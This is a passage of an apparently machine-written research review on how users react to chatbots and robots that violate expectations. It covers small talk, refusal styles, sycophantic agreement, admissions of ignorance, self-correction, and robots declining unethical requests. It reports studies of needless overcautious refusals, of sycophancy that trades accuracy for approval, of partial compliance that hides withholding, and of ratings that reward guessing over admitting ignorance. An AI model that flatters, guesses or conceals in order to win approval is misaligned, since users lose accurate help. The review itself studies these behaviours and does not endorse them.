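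Like low expectations, more accurate ones may not please users. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), a study of search tools that answer in conversation, found that showing users how the agent worked stabilised the violations of their expectations but lowered their satisfaction.

### Humanlike chatbots and angry customers

A name and a face can also raise expectations, even when the company makes no claim about what its chatbot can do. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2021) began with 461,689 customer chats that a telecommunications company recorded in 2016 and 2017. The company's chatbot had a cartoon portrait, a name, and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. The researchers couldn't remove these features, so they counted how often customers typed the chatbot's name, as a sign that the customers were treating it like a person.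 They measured anger by the share of angry words. Among angry customers, those who used the name more were less satisfied.

That result is weak by itself, because customers rated only about 7.5% of the chats, and an angry customer may type the chatbot's name to scold it. Crolic and colleagues therefore ran four experiments. The first varied both the customer's anger and how humanlike the chatbot was. Angry customers were again less satisfied with the humanlike version, and after using it they also thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it. Customers who weren't angry slightly preferred the humanlike version.

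In one experiment, the harm to the company's reputation disappeared when the chatbot solved the customer's problem. In another, the negative effect disappeared when the researchers lowered people's expectations of the humanlike chatbot beforehand. The second result is good evidence that inflated expectations caused the harm. The experiments also suggest that any prediction should account for the user's mood. Crolic and colleagues argue that angry people are quicker to hold others responsible and to punish them, especially when something blocks their goal. A user whose request has just been refused may be in a similar state.

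Attentive replies can partly make up for a plain appearance. Eun Go, who led an earlier experiment, told Penn State that people appreciate a responsive chatbot much more when it looks less human. Even a small change, such as acknowledging the user's message before answering it, can make a chatbot seem more responsive.

### Small talk from commercial assistants

*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to an assistant that is friendlier than they expect. Participants read a script and imagined themselves as the customer. In the first experiment, 386 people read a chat about a late order. In one version, the AI representative immediately asked how it could help. In the other, it first talked about the flu, asked what precautions the customer was taking, and approved of their plan to get vaccinated. Satisfaction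 averaged 4.91 out of 7 with the small talk and 5.79 without it.

The second experiment repeated this with 387 people and added two measures. Small talk made the representative's behaviour more unexpected (4.04, compared with 2.57 without it), made the conversation more awkward (3.35, compared with 2.05), and lowered satisfaction (5.27, compared with 5.90). Even with the small talk, average satisfaction was well above the midpoint of the scale, and average awkwardness was below it.

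In the third experiment, 388 people earned ten points, which they believed were worth 20 cents each, and decided how many to give to the AI representative. They understood that their choice could influence the technology's development. On average, they gave 5.40 points after small talk and 6.03 without it, a difference of about 13 cents. Dharmaputri and colleagues report a one-sided p value of 0.022. The usual two-sided value is about 0.04, so the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests. The result is still more informative than another rating, because people believed they were giving something up. But donating points towards a technology's development is quite different from following an assistant's advice or continuing a task with it.

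In all three of these experiments, the small talk lasted six turns, so it also kept the customer waiting, which people may dislike even when they expect it. The fourth experiment partly deals with this problem, because all 403 participants read a chat with small talk. Satisfaction was 4.92 when the talk served the customer's goal, such as a question about coffee preferences in a shop for coffee machines, and 3.69 when it was irrelevant. Relevant talk was also less unexpected (3.90 against 4.86) and less awkward (2.88 against 4.05). The experiment can't show whether relevant talk is worse than no small talk, because it didn't include a chat without any.

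Dharmaputri and colleagues argue that small talk violates expectations, that the violation makes the conversation awkward, and that awkwardness lowers satisfaction. They test this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps. The strength of the whole chain should be the product of its links. For the second experiment, their figures give

0.729 × 0.488 × (−0.641) = −0.228,

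where the three numbers are the links from small talk to violation, from violation to awkwardness, and from awkwardness to satisfaction. The reported value for the chain is −0.264. The analysis also leaves a direct effect of small talk, which they describe as part of the harm that the chain doesn't explain. But the reported direct effect is positive (0.145), which would mean that small talk slightly *raised* satisfaction among people who found the chat equally unexpected and awkward. The same number and p value appear again for the link from violation to satisfaction, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

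Other figures have lost or gained a minus sign. In the third experiment, the chain is reported as positive, but its interval has a lower limit (0.614) above its upper limit (0.302), which makes sense only if all three numbers should be negative. In the fourth, the link from violation to awkwardness is reported as −0.419, which would mean that more surprising talk felt less awkward. If that link is positive, the links multiply to 0.159, the value reported for the chain.

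These corrections mostly support the proposed explanation, and they don't affect the differences between the groups. A more serious problem is that participants rated surprise, awkwardness and satisfaction after reading the same script, so someone who disliked the chat for any reason could have rated it worse on all three scales. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that people disliked this small talk than that the violated expectation was the cause.

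The result for relevant talk is the most useful one for understanding how users react to correct behaviour. The budget note from the first section is also unrequested, but it serves the purpose of the application. If relevance softens surprise there too, users should mind the note less than they mind a conversation about the flu. Mentioning the grant limit should help, because it shows how the error affects the user's goal.

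### Whether high standing protects an agent

None of these experiments fully tested the role of communicator reward valence, because none varied an agent's overall standing and then had it do something ambiguous. Neither Dharmaputri and colleagues nor the Karlsruhe experiment varied the agent's standing. Lew and Walther suggest that reward valence may have been too low in their impersonal shop chat for violations to matter, but they didn't measure it. Grimes and colleagues varied whether people believed they were talking to a human, which changes expectations as well as standing.

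Labels that claim expertise come closer to manipulating reward valence, because competence is one part of it. Liu and Zhang (2026) report the largest experiment of this kind in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, and they treat a professional label as a source of reward valence. Their 491 participants read about an AI system for health questions. First, a passage written like media coverage stressed either the benefits or the dangers of such systems. The system was then presented as either "DocAI", designed and trained for medical consultation, or "ChatAI", a general-purpose system. Finally, a report from earlier users described it as better or worse than they had expected. Participants rated their attitude to using the system, their intention to use it and how risky it seemed.

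Good reports and the professional label both improved all three ratings on average, but the label improved attitude and intention most when the media passage had stressed dangers and the report was good. The regression coefficients imply that, among people who had read about dangers, the intention to use DocAI averaged about 4.9 out of 7 after a good report and 3.7 after a bad one. For ChatAI the averages were about 4.0 and 3.7, so the label made no difference to intention after a bad report.

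Among people who had read about dangers and then a bad report, the coefficients imply an average perceived risk rating of about 4.2 for DocAI and 4.7 for ChatAI. The professional label therefore made DocAI seem somewhat less dangerous, but people were no more willing to use it than to use ChatAI.

Participants in this experiment neither used the systems nor saw their replies. They learned only that other people's expectations had been exceeded or disappointed, so the experiment is further from an actual violation than its design suggests. A report that a system was clearer and more reliable than expected is also a good review, and might have had the same effect without mentioning expectations. The three-way interactions, which test whether the label and the report have different effects after different media passages, were small. The interaction for intention was close to the threshold for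 statistical significance and crossed it in some of the analyses.

Across the experiments, claiming competence did more to raise expectations of the agent than to protect it when it fell short. Rheu and colleagues found that people penalised the "expert" more for generic feedback, and Khadpe and colleagues found that people were less inclined to keep using the "professional". Liu and Zhang found no effect on people's intentions after bad news. A developer that advertises an assistant as an expert should therefore not expect the label to excuse the assistant's mistakes.

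Warmth seems to work differently. When Khadpe and colleagues used warm metaphors, participants were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 against 3.85). They also wrote more (101 words against 82) and talked with it for about four minutes longer. Conversation length is one of the few measures of behaviour in these experiments, although a longer chat can reflect curiosity as well as cooperation. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, participants used the same conversational AI after reading that its motives were caring or manipulative, or that it had none. Those who perceived a caring motive found it more trustworthy and better at its job. Neither experiment tested whether people react better to an unpleasant surprise from an agent they see as warm.

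Burgoon's theory adds competence and liking into a single total, but in these experiments they have opposite effects. This may be because competence is easy to check. An expert label leads users to expect a certain level of performance, and each reply can then fall short of it. A caring motive sets no such standard, so users can keep interpreting replies in light of that motive.

However, the poor results of expert labels don't refute the theory. Generic feedback and bad reviews are plainly bad, so a communicator's standing shouldn't matter much in those cases. An expert label might still help with an unrequested correction by giving the user a reason to check it.

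## Experiments on refusals, corrections and disagreement by language models

In more recent experiments, large language models refuse requests and disagree with users. People usually like these replies less than compliant or agreeable ones, and expectancy violation is only one of at least three possible causes.

Suppose the charity worker asks the assistant to add a sentence saying that an accountant has audited the budget. No accountant has, so the assistant refuses. The refusal might annoy the worker because they didn't expect it, because they still don't have the sentence, or because the assistant lectured them about honesty. A developer would have to address each cause differently. Warning users in advance would reduce the surprise, and rewording the refusal would improve its tone. Neither would give the worker the sentence, but offering to write a true one about who checked the figures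 might help.

### Ways of refusing

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one on the model's technical limits and one on requests its policies restricted. Participants found a brief refusal without a reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated refusals that directed them to something else.

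Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, also varied the user's motive. In their experiment, 480 people in the United States each sent two prepared requests to each of four chatbots, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The requests looked harmless on their own. Before asking how vaccines work, for example, a participant read either that they were a medical student with an assignment or that they were writing a speech falsely claiming that vaccines are harmful.

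GPT-4o had written five replies to each request in advance. A flat refusal gave no reason, a second kind of refusal explained itself, and a redirection offered related information instead. Partial compliance gave general information without the specifics, and without saying that it was holding anything back. Full compliance answered the question. The regression coefficients that Zheng and colleagues published imply these averages on seven-point scales:

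| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 | 5.96 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.28 | 3.41 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with explanation | 2.84 | 3.30 | 4.61 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.24 | 4.57 | 4.25 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 2.51 | 5.15 | 3.60 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and partial compliance by 1.41. The negative effect of partial compliance was less than half that of a flat refusal on all seven measures of people's reactions, including three that are not in the table.

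Participants may have preferred partial compliance partly because many didn't notice that it was a refusal. They rated the chatbot's level of compliance only 1.34 points lower for partial compliance than for full compliance, but 4.18 points lower for a flat refusal. They also found partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with an explanation, although it conceals that the chatbot is withholding something. (A later section considers whether that is honest.) Partial compliance therefore reduces all three possible causes of dislike at once, since it doesn't startle the user, provides some information and contains no rebuke. Comparing a flat refusal with an explained one gives better evidence about the effect of wording, because neither gives the user what they asked for. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction by 0.77 points, but explained refusals still scored well below partial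 compliance.

### Malicious motives

The results for motives are easy to misread. Zheng and colleagues report that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones, because the terms for that combination in their regression are negative. But the regression also includes a term for whether the chatbot's decision suited the motive. That follows automatically from the motive and from whether the chatbot complied, so the terms are meaningful only when one adds them up. For a flat refusal, they give these changes in satisfaction compared with a full answer to a benign request:

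benign motive: −3.14 − 0.80 = −3.94

malicious motive: −3.14 + 0.47 − 0.61 = −3.28

When their motive was malicious, participants were less dissatisfied with a flat refusal and rated it about one point more ethically appropriate.

Participants still preferred full compliance, whatever the motive behind the request. By the same calculation, full compliance with a malicious request lowered satisfaction by 0.33 points, compared with 1.58 for partial compliance. Participants even rated full compliance with a malicious request as more ethically appropriate than any way of refusing it.

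This is less alarming than it sounds, because participants were playing a role and the researchers had checked that the replies contained nothing harmful. An accurate account of how vaccines work isn't much use to someone who wants to lie about them. Because the replies were harmless, many of the refusals were also hard to justify. The motive appeared in the participant's instructions and not in the request, so an assistant that refused to explain vaccines would have been overcautious. The experiment is therefore better evidence about needless refusals than about correct ones.

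### Whether the refusals violated expectations

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people judge a reply mainly by its "alignment" with their expectations, which seems to support the surprise explanation. However, they use the word for two variables. They manipulated the first, "guardrail alignment", by having the chatbots answer benign requests and refuse malicious ones for some participants, and do the reverse for the rest. They measured the second, called just "alignment", by asking participants after each reply how far it matched "expectations regarding how much and what information should be shared".

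The conclusion depends on the expectation rating. The published effect sizes imply that this rating accounts for about 60% of the variation in satisfaction, while the motive accounts for almost none. But, as in the small-talk experiments, participants rated expectations and satisfaction after the same reply, so annoyance could have lowered both. The wording also mixes predictive and normative expectations, so a low score could mean "I didn't think it would refuse" or "it ought to have told me".

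### How models refuse, and how training scores them

Zheng and colleagues also tested five reward models, which score replies during training, and used GPT-4o as a sixth judge. These judges often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal. When shown a malicious motive, several ranked flat refusal first. Nine language models from 2025 or earlier rarely used partial compliance when answering the same requests.

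The reward models undervalue partial compliance relative to how much users approve of it. That isn't necessarily a fault, because a developer may want a model to refuse openly when it detects a malicious motive. But when the motive is unknown, as it usually is, training on such scores would push a model towards the replies that users like least.

The tone of refusals has also changed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the refusals. About 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, and none hedged. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024, but in only 0% to 4% by early 2026. Even when requests concerned suicide or self-harm, around 40% of refusals described what the user wanted as wrong.

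Models often tried to help in another way, offering an alternative in 55% of refusals and supplying one in 39%. Li and colleagues studied only the replies, so they can't tell how users reacted. But the findings make complaints about refusals in ordinary use harder to interpret, because a typical refusal also includes a moral judgement.

### Admitting ignorance

Some assistants decline questions they can't answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each read 18 questions on subjects such as health and law, with a mix of true and false replies from an AI system. Most groups also saw two or four replies stating that the system was unable to answer, and half of these groups got a reason, such as conflicting information.

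On five-point scales, participants rated false answers 0.82 points less accurate and 0.75 points less satisfying than true ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Yet they were much less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. Refusals given without a reason averaged about 1.2 for satisfaction, roughly 2.3 points below true answers.

This creates a poor incentive for training. Suppose an assistant is unsure, and p is the probability that its guess is right. Compared with a true answer, the expected loss of satisfaction is

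guessing: 0.75 × (1 − p)

refusing: 2.3

Guessing loses less for every value of p, including zero. An assistant trained only on these ratings would learn never to admit ignorance.

When refusals were rare, giving a reason for them raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91, but satisfaction with false answers was still higher, at about 3. When there were four refusals, giving a reason made no reliable difference (1.24 without it and 1.41 with it). Participants thought the answers the refusing system did give were no more accurate than those of a system that always answered.

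If people disliked refusals mainly because they were unexpected, they should have minded them less when they met more of them. They didn't, which is weak evidence against that explanation. Satisfaction with unexplained refusals was the same at both frequencies, and satisfaction with explained refusals was lower when they were more common. But the difference between two and four refusals in 18 replies may be too small to change what people expect, and ratings of 1.2 had almost no room to fall. Nahar and colleagues also asked people how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", so people may have given refusals low scores because there was no answer to rate. The questions had known answers, so the refusals were correct only in that they contained nothing false.

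Instead of refusing, an assistant can answer and mark how uncertain it is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested such marks in a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help. Marks on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Marks on the relations stated in an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. If cooperation means following the assistant, marking words or parts of words increased it without making people's decisions safer.

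### Accuracy and approval

Unlike a refusal, disagreement gives the user a full reply, though perhaps not the one they hoped for. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement, point out faulty reasoning, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. A "soft-sycophantic" persona looked for merit in the user's views and criticised them gently, while a "hard-sycophantic" one agreed even when that made its replies less accurate. The baseline had no special instructions.

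Naveed and Fain first measured accuracy without human participants. Each persona answered factual questions, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a different answer. The objective persona ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, and the baseline with 59.6%. Without this pressure, the personas all scored 53% to 54% on general-knowledge questions, so the instructions had affected how readily the model changed its answers under pressure, not its general knowledge.

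They then ran two studies with people. In the first, 200 people talked with one of the personas about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from a persona. The ratings in the table are on five-point scales and come from the discussions, while the last two columns come from the emails.

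| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective | Gain in writing score (0 to 5) | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – | 0.34 | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 | 0.24 | 8.8 |

People also trusted the objective persona less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26). These differences are clear, but the objective persona's average ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust were still all above 3.6 out of 5. People exchanged about as many messages with it as with the others and changed their opinions about as often. However, their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6% with the baseline.

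The emails were about equally good despite the lower approval ratings. After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain estimate that the objective persona's group scored 0.03 points higher than the baseline group, with a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.18, which makes a serious loss of quality unlikely. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated the harm done by disagreement.

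However, the approval ratings came from the debaters, not from the writers who did the work. The writers may not have disliked the objective persona, because someone who asks for feedback expects some criticism. They also had to request feedback at least twice, so they couldn't abandon the assistant as an ordinary user could. The emails were short and easy, and a language model graded them.

The accuracy figures come from another setting. Participants debated policies on which reasonable people differ, so their ratings don't show how they would have treated an assistant that held to a correct fact. Naveed and Fain acknowledge this, and also say they can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. The low scores for respect suggest that tone played a part, and surprise may have too. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of test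 questions, so people used to ordinary assistants might find the objective persona unusually argumentative. Ratings were no better when the assistant flattered participants more than the baseline did, which would fit this explanation, but nobody asked the participants what they expected.

### Friendly disagreement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. In a vignette experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either sided with them or agreed with Reddit. In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant that either defended or condemned their actions.

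In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic replies 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic assistant 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

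The critical replies in the vignette study were correct by an ethical standard, if one accepts Reddit's verdicts, but those in the live conversations may not have been, because Cheng and colleagues had instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some users therefore had good reason to dislike it.

The vignette study is the best evidence here on tone, because it presented both verdicts in two styles, one machine-like and one like a close friend. Based on the published coefficients, siding with the user appears to have raised the intention to return by 0.83 points when the reply was machine-like, but by only about 0.26 when it was friendly. For moral trust, the belief that the model has integrity, the corresponding figures are 0.61 and roughly zero. On both measures, a friendly tone therefore removed most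 of the penalty for disagreeing. Tone had no effect on how people judged the conflict, so friendly criticism was no less persuasive. The result for the intention to return is only just statistically significant, and Cheng and colleagues report no similar effect for the quality ratings.

These experiments compare agreement with disagreement, so they can't show whether people enjoyed the agreement or resented the disagreement. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They had 500 people chat briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled, and then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance.

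Users who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. So users who prefer sycophancy may not be mistaking it for expertise, and almost half of the users preferred something else.

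All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, so tone is a less likely explanation than in Naveed and Fain's study. It is still possible, because the researchers used a second step to remove validating and affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies, and replies without such language can seem cold.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people, most of whom had 12 conversations with one of the assistants. People continued to find the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral and challenging ones, and its lead over the neutral one in making them feel understood grew. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. This suggests that surprise was not the main reason people disliked the less agreeable assistants, since dislike caused by surprise should fade as people get used to an assistant.

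Even so, about 84% of the people assigned to an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and the dropout rate didn't differ reliably between the three assistants. This shows that people can keep working with a challenging assistant for weeks when they have a reason to, but the researchers paid them to finish, so it's unclear whether they would have continued for free.

### Correcting its own mistakes

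An assistant that corrects itself contradicts something the user may have come to believe, but takes the blame. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 120 people in which a friendly chatbot called Drew made small talk and then stated a common misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

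All three corrections worked about equally well, reducing belief in the false statement by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But participants rated Drew as more trustworthy when Drew made the correction (5.59) than when Dr. Kerry (4.79) or the web page (4.76) did. Ratings of Drew's expertise followed the same pattern. Several participants said they saw the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said that the error made the bot "feel more real".

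Sen and Lee found that people trust a chatbot that corrects its own mistake more than one whose mistake somebody else points out. They conclude that correcting itself saved the chatbot's credibility from damage, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it had no group in which Drew made no mistake and no measure of trust from before the error. The groups were also small, and the reported statistics imply that the main analyses included only 102 of the 120 participants.

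People who had disclosed more about themselves to Drew also changed their beliefs more when Drew made the correction, but not when it came from elsewhere. This fits Burgoon's idea of reward valence, which suggests that liking an assistant makes people more receptive to unwelcome news from it. But the correlation was modest (0.38), and people reported on the relationship after the correction, which may have affected how close they felt.

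Users probably find it easier to accept an assistant correcting itself than correcting them. In the budget example, the charity worker made the mistake, so the note hurts their pride a little. None of these experiments has an assistant point out a user's factual error without being asked.

### Designs that could separate the explanations

A refusal can leave users less satisfied because it surprises them, because they don't get the result, or because its tone is harsh. Comparing an unexpected, harsh refusal with a friendly answer measures all three effects together. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter can give the same refusal in two tones, much as Cheng and colleagues did with their verdicts. To isolate the effect of surprise, the experimenter can give the same refusal to users who expect it and users who don't. The loss of satisfaction that remains when a refusal is expected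 and friendly comes almost entirely from not getting the result.

Under Burgoon's theory, the effects of surprise, refusal and tone do not simply add up. If surprise intensifies reactions to unpleasant conduct, users should react more strongly to a harsh tone when they don't expect it. Testing this requires a group for each of the eight combinations of expected or unexpected behaviour, answer or refusal, and friendly or harsh tone. With fewer groups, a researcher could mistake the added effect of surprise for the effect of the harsh tone itself.

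The hardest part of these experiments is changing what users expect without changing anything else. A warning that the assistant won't write false statements also gives users a reason for the refusal, and reasons help even when they don't change expectations. A series of earlier refusals makes the next one less surprising, but may also convince users that the assistant is useless. Experimenters can reduce this problem by asking all users, just before the reply, how likely they think a refusal is and how competent they think the assistant is.

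The design also needs an outcome other than a rating, such as what the user does next. If a charity worker asks the assistant to write falsely that an accountant audited the budget, and the assistant refuses and offers a true sentence instead, the experimenter can record whether the worker uses that sentence, types the false one, or takes the request to another assistant.

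## Experiments with social robots

Many of the refusals in the language-model experiments were unnecessary. Experiments with social robots, which are built to talk and interact with people, have more often tested refusals that most people would think right. In one experiment, a robot declines to look for money in an absent student's wallet. Robots also have bodies, so people form expectations from how they look and move as well as from what they say.

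### What a body adds

People expect a lot from robots that look human. *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2020) cites research in which people credited humanoid robots with general social skills. It adds that the media report robots' successes more than their failures, and that most people have never met a social robot, so they can't correct this impression from experience. *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) reviews evidence that a humanlike design can make people more willing to accept a robot, but also leads them to expect more ability and to assume it will follow social norms.

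These expectations could help or harm a robot that refuses an unethical request. People who assume that the robot follows social norms should be less surprised when it refuses to steal, but more surprised if it refuses rudely.

Movement may raise expectations further. *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, on Criminal Law Library Blog, describes a Drexel University experiment on expressiveness and errors in which 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot. The men reported less trust when Pepper made conversational mistakes. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* suggests, as a lesson for developers, that gaze and gestures lead people to expect a competent social partner. But Pepper was wrong in these conversations, so the experiment can't show whether an expressive robot also loses more trust when it is right.

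Having a body also lets a robot stand too close to people, stare at them or touch them, the kinds of behaviour for which Burgoon developed expectancy violations theory. These acts can be ambiguous. *Using Expectancy Violations Theory to Understand Robot Touch Interpretation* (2020) reports that earlier studies of robots touching people found both good and bad reactions, and applies the theory to explain the difference.

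### A robot's skill and its expected role

Horstmann and Krämer tested how much a robot's behaviour matters compared with what people have heard about it. Their 162 participants, nearly all university students, met a small humanoid robot called Nao. All first read that Nao had highly developed conversational skills. Some then read that it would help people with exhausting tasks, while the others read that it would surpass humans and take over many of their tasks.

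The robot Nao played a guessing game with each participant, and then the two asked each other personal questions. An experimenter in the next room secretly controlled Nao. In the low-skill version, Nao made grammatical mistakes, misunderstood several answers and sometimes accepted only "yes" or "no".

| Average rating (1 to 5) | High skill | Low skill | Described as assistant | Described as competitor |
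|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.03 | 3.38 | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| Sociability | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.06 |
| The interaction as a whole | 4.23 | 3.61 | 4.08 | 3.77 |

Skill had the largest effect, while the robot's expected role reliably affected only how sociable it seemed. The published coefficient for skill is larger for sociability (0.54) than for competence (0.28), but the averages show a larger effect on competence, so the two coefficients were probably swapped.

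Horstmann and Krämer had also predicted that people would find a skilled competitor threatening and prefer a clumsy one. They found no sign of this, although their sample gave them only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of clumsiness itself. All participants had read that Nao was skilled, so only the skilled version met their expectations. People who expected a clumsy robot might have disliked the misunderstandings just as much.

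### Few tests of reward valence

Very few experiments have varied both how rewarding a robot seems and how it then behaves. Three come close, but the robots in them never refuse, correct or contradict anyone.

Horstmann and Krämer's experiment is one of the three. *When a Robot Violates Expectations* (2020), their early analysis of part of the same data, lists reward valence in its subtitle as one of the influences they studied. A future helper should seem more rewarding than a future rival, but being a helper did not protect the clumsy robot from poor evaluations. As with the expert labels on chatbots, this result doesn't refute Burgoon's theory, because repeatedly misunderstanding someone is plainly bad conduct.

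The evidence on eye contact is more ambiguous. In a laboratory experiment with the robot Wakamaru, researchers made the robot likeable or unlikeable and had it either meet participants' gaze or look away. People who disliked the robot kept further away when it looked at them more, while those who liked it kept about the same distance either way. This fits the theory well, and it is based on behaviour rather than ratings. People who disliked the robot also disclosed less to it. Disclosure is a form of cooperation, but they withheld information because of dislike, not necessarily because anything had surprised them, and eye contact from a robot may not violate any expectation.

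*How social distance shapes human–robot interaction* (Kim and Mutlu, 2014) reports less consistent results from two experiments with 32 people each. In the first, participants played a card-matching game with a robot that acted as either their supervisor or their subordinate. They had a better experience with the supervisor when it was close, and with the subordinate when it kept its distance. Status is part of reward valence, so people may have welcomed closeness from the more rewarding robot. But Burgoon found that people expect those of lower status to keep their distance, so the subordinate may simply have broken a stronger expectation when it came close.

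In Kim and Mutlu's second experiment, people cooperating with the robot preferred it at a distance, while people competing with it preferred it close. If a partner is more rewarding than a rival, this is the opposite of what Burgoon's theory predicts.

A robot can also become rewarding by doing someone a favour. In *Understanding reciprocity in human–robot interactions through completion of a pregiving favor*, an experiment with 72 people, those whom the robot Pepper had helped were more likely to agree when it later asked them to buy a ticket. Agreeing to a request is much closer to cooperation than giving a rating is. However, people may have felt they owed the robot something without thinking any better of it. A researcher could test reward valence by having the robot do some participants a favour and then refuse a request from every participant.

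### Refusing an unethical request

*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, by Briggs, Williams and colleagues, argues that robots which understand language will inevitably receive commands that could harm people, and must be able to reject such commands. It treats how to refuse as a separate problem from when to refuse.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested the wording of refusals. They used politeness theory, in which "face" is the public self-image that people want others to respect. Refusing a request on moral grounds threatens the requester's face because it implies disapproval of what they wanted. Jackson and colleagues predicted that the best refusal would be one whose severity matched how wrong the request was.

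In one experiment, 58 people watched videos of the robot Pepper teaching two students to play Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replied either with a tactful question, such as whether the student was sure they should be asking, or with a rebuke that called the request wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

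The rebuke seemed far too harsh for the request for a hint, and this was the only combination that clearly made Pepper less likeable than before. There was weaker evidence that the question was too gentle for the request about the wallet, but it did not noticeably reduce Pepper's likeability. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of gentleness.

The harshness ratings support their prediction better than the likeability ratings do. If likeability depended on matching the reply to the offence, a rebuke should have made Pepper more likeable when the request was serious. A simpler model, in which a rebuke makes the robot less likeable whatever the request, explained the likeability ratings almost as well as any other. But a tactful refusal did not detectably reduce Pepper's likeability, even though it denied the student's request. The people rating Pepper were not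 the ones it had refused, which probably made it easier for them to approve.

Too much tact could weaken moral norms. *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) raises the concern that robots can influence what people consider acceptable. Earlier work had found that even a robot's simple questions could do this. In the Battleship experiment, however, the wording of the refusal did not change how permissible people thought the request was. Jackson and colleagues suggest this was because neither reply implied willingness to comply. An assistant that asks for details before refusing might seem willing.

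*Social Robot Interaction Design to Mitigate Risk in Sensitive and Adverse Contexts* (Mott, 2024) tested a wider range of replies. In the scenario, two people and a robot are building a circuit together. While one person is out of the room, the other asks the robot to reveal the absent teammate's payment code, help cheat on the task, agree that the teammate is unqualified, or play a harmless prank.

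The robot replied in four styles. When blunt, it said that the request was absolutely wrong. When formal, it apologised and said that "on this team, we don't ask such things". When familiar, it called the person "friend" and joked about getting into trouble. When vague, it only expressed surprise. Mott had 31 people make the requests to a physical robot and 200 others watch videos of the same exchanges.

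| Reply | Appropriate: in person | Appropriate: video | Effective: in person | Effective: video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.11 | 5.77 | 5.32 | 5.17 |
| Formal | 5.85 | 6.15 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| Familiar | 4.62 | 5.25 | 4.12 | 4.62 |
| Vague | 4.62 | 5.15 | 3.65 | 4.05 |

Higher numbers on these seven-point scales are better. (Mott's description of the questionnaire reverses the appropriateness scale, but this is probably a mistake, since participants' written comments also favoured the direct replies.) Participants rated the formal refusal as the most appropriate and about as likely to work as the blunt one. They didn't want the robot to hint. One participant complained that the robot sometimes gave neither a yes nor a no.

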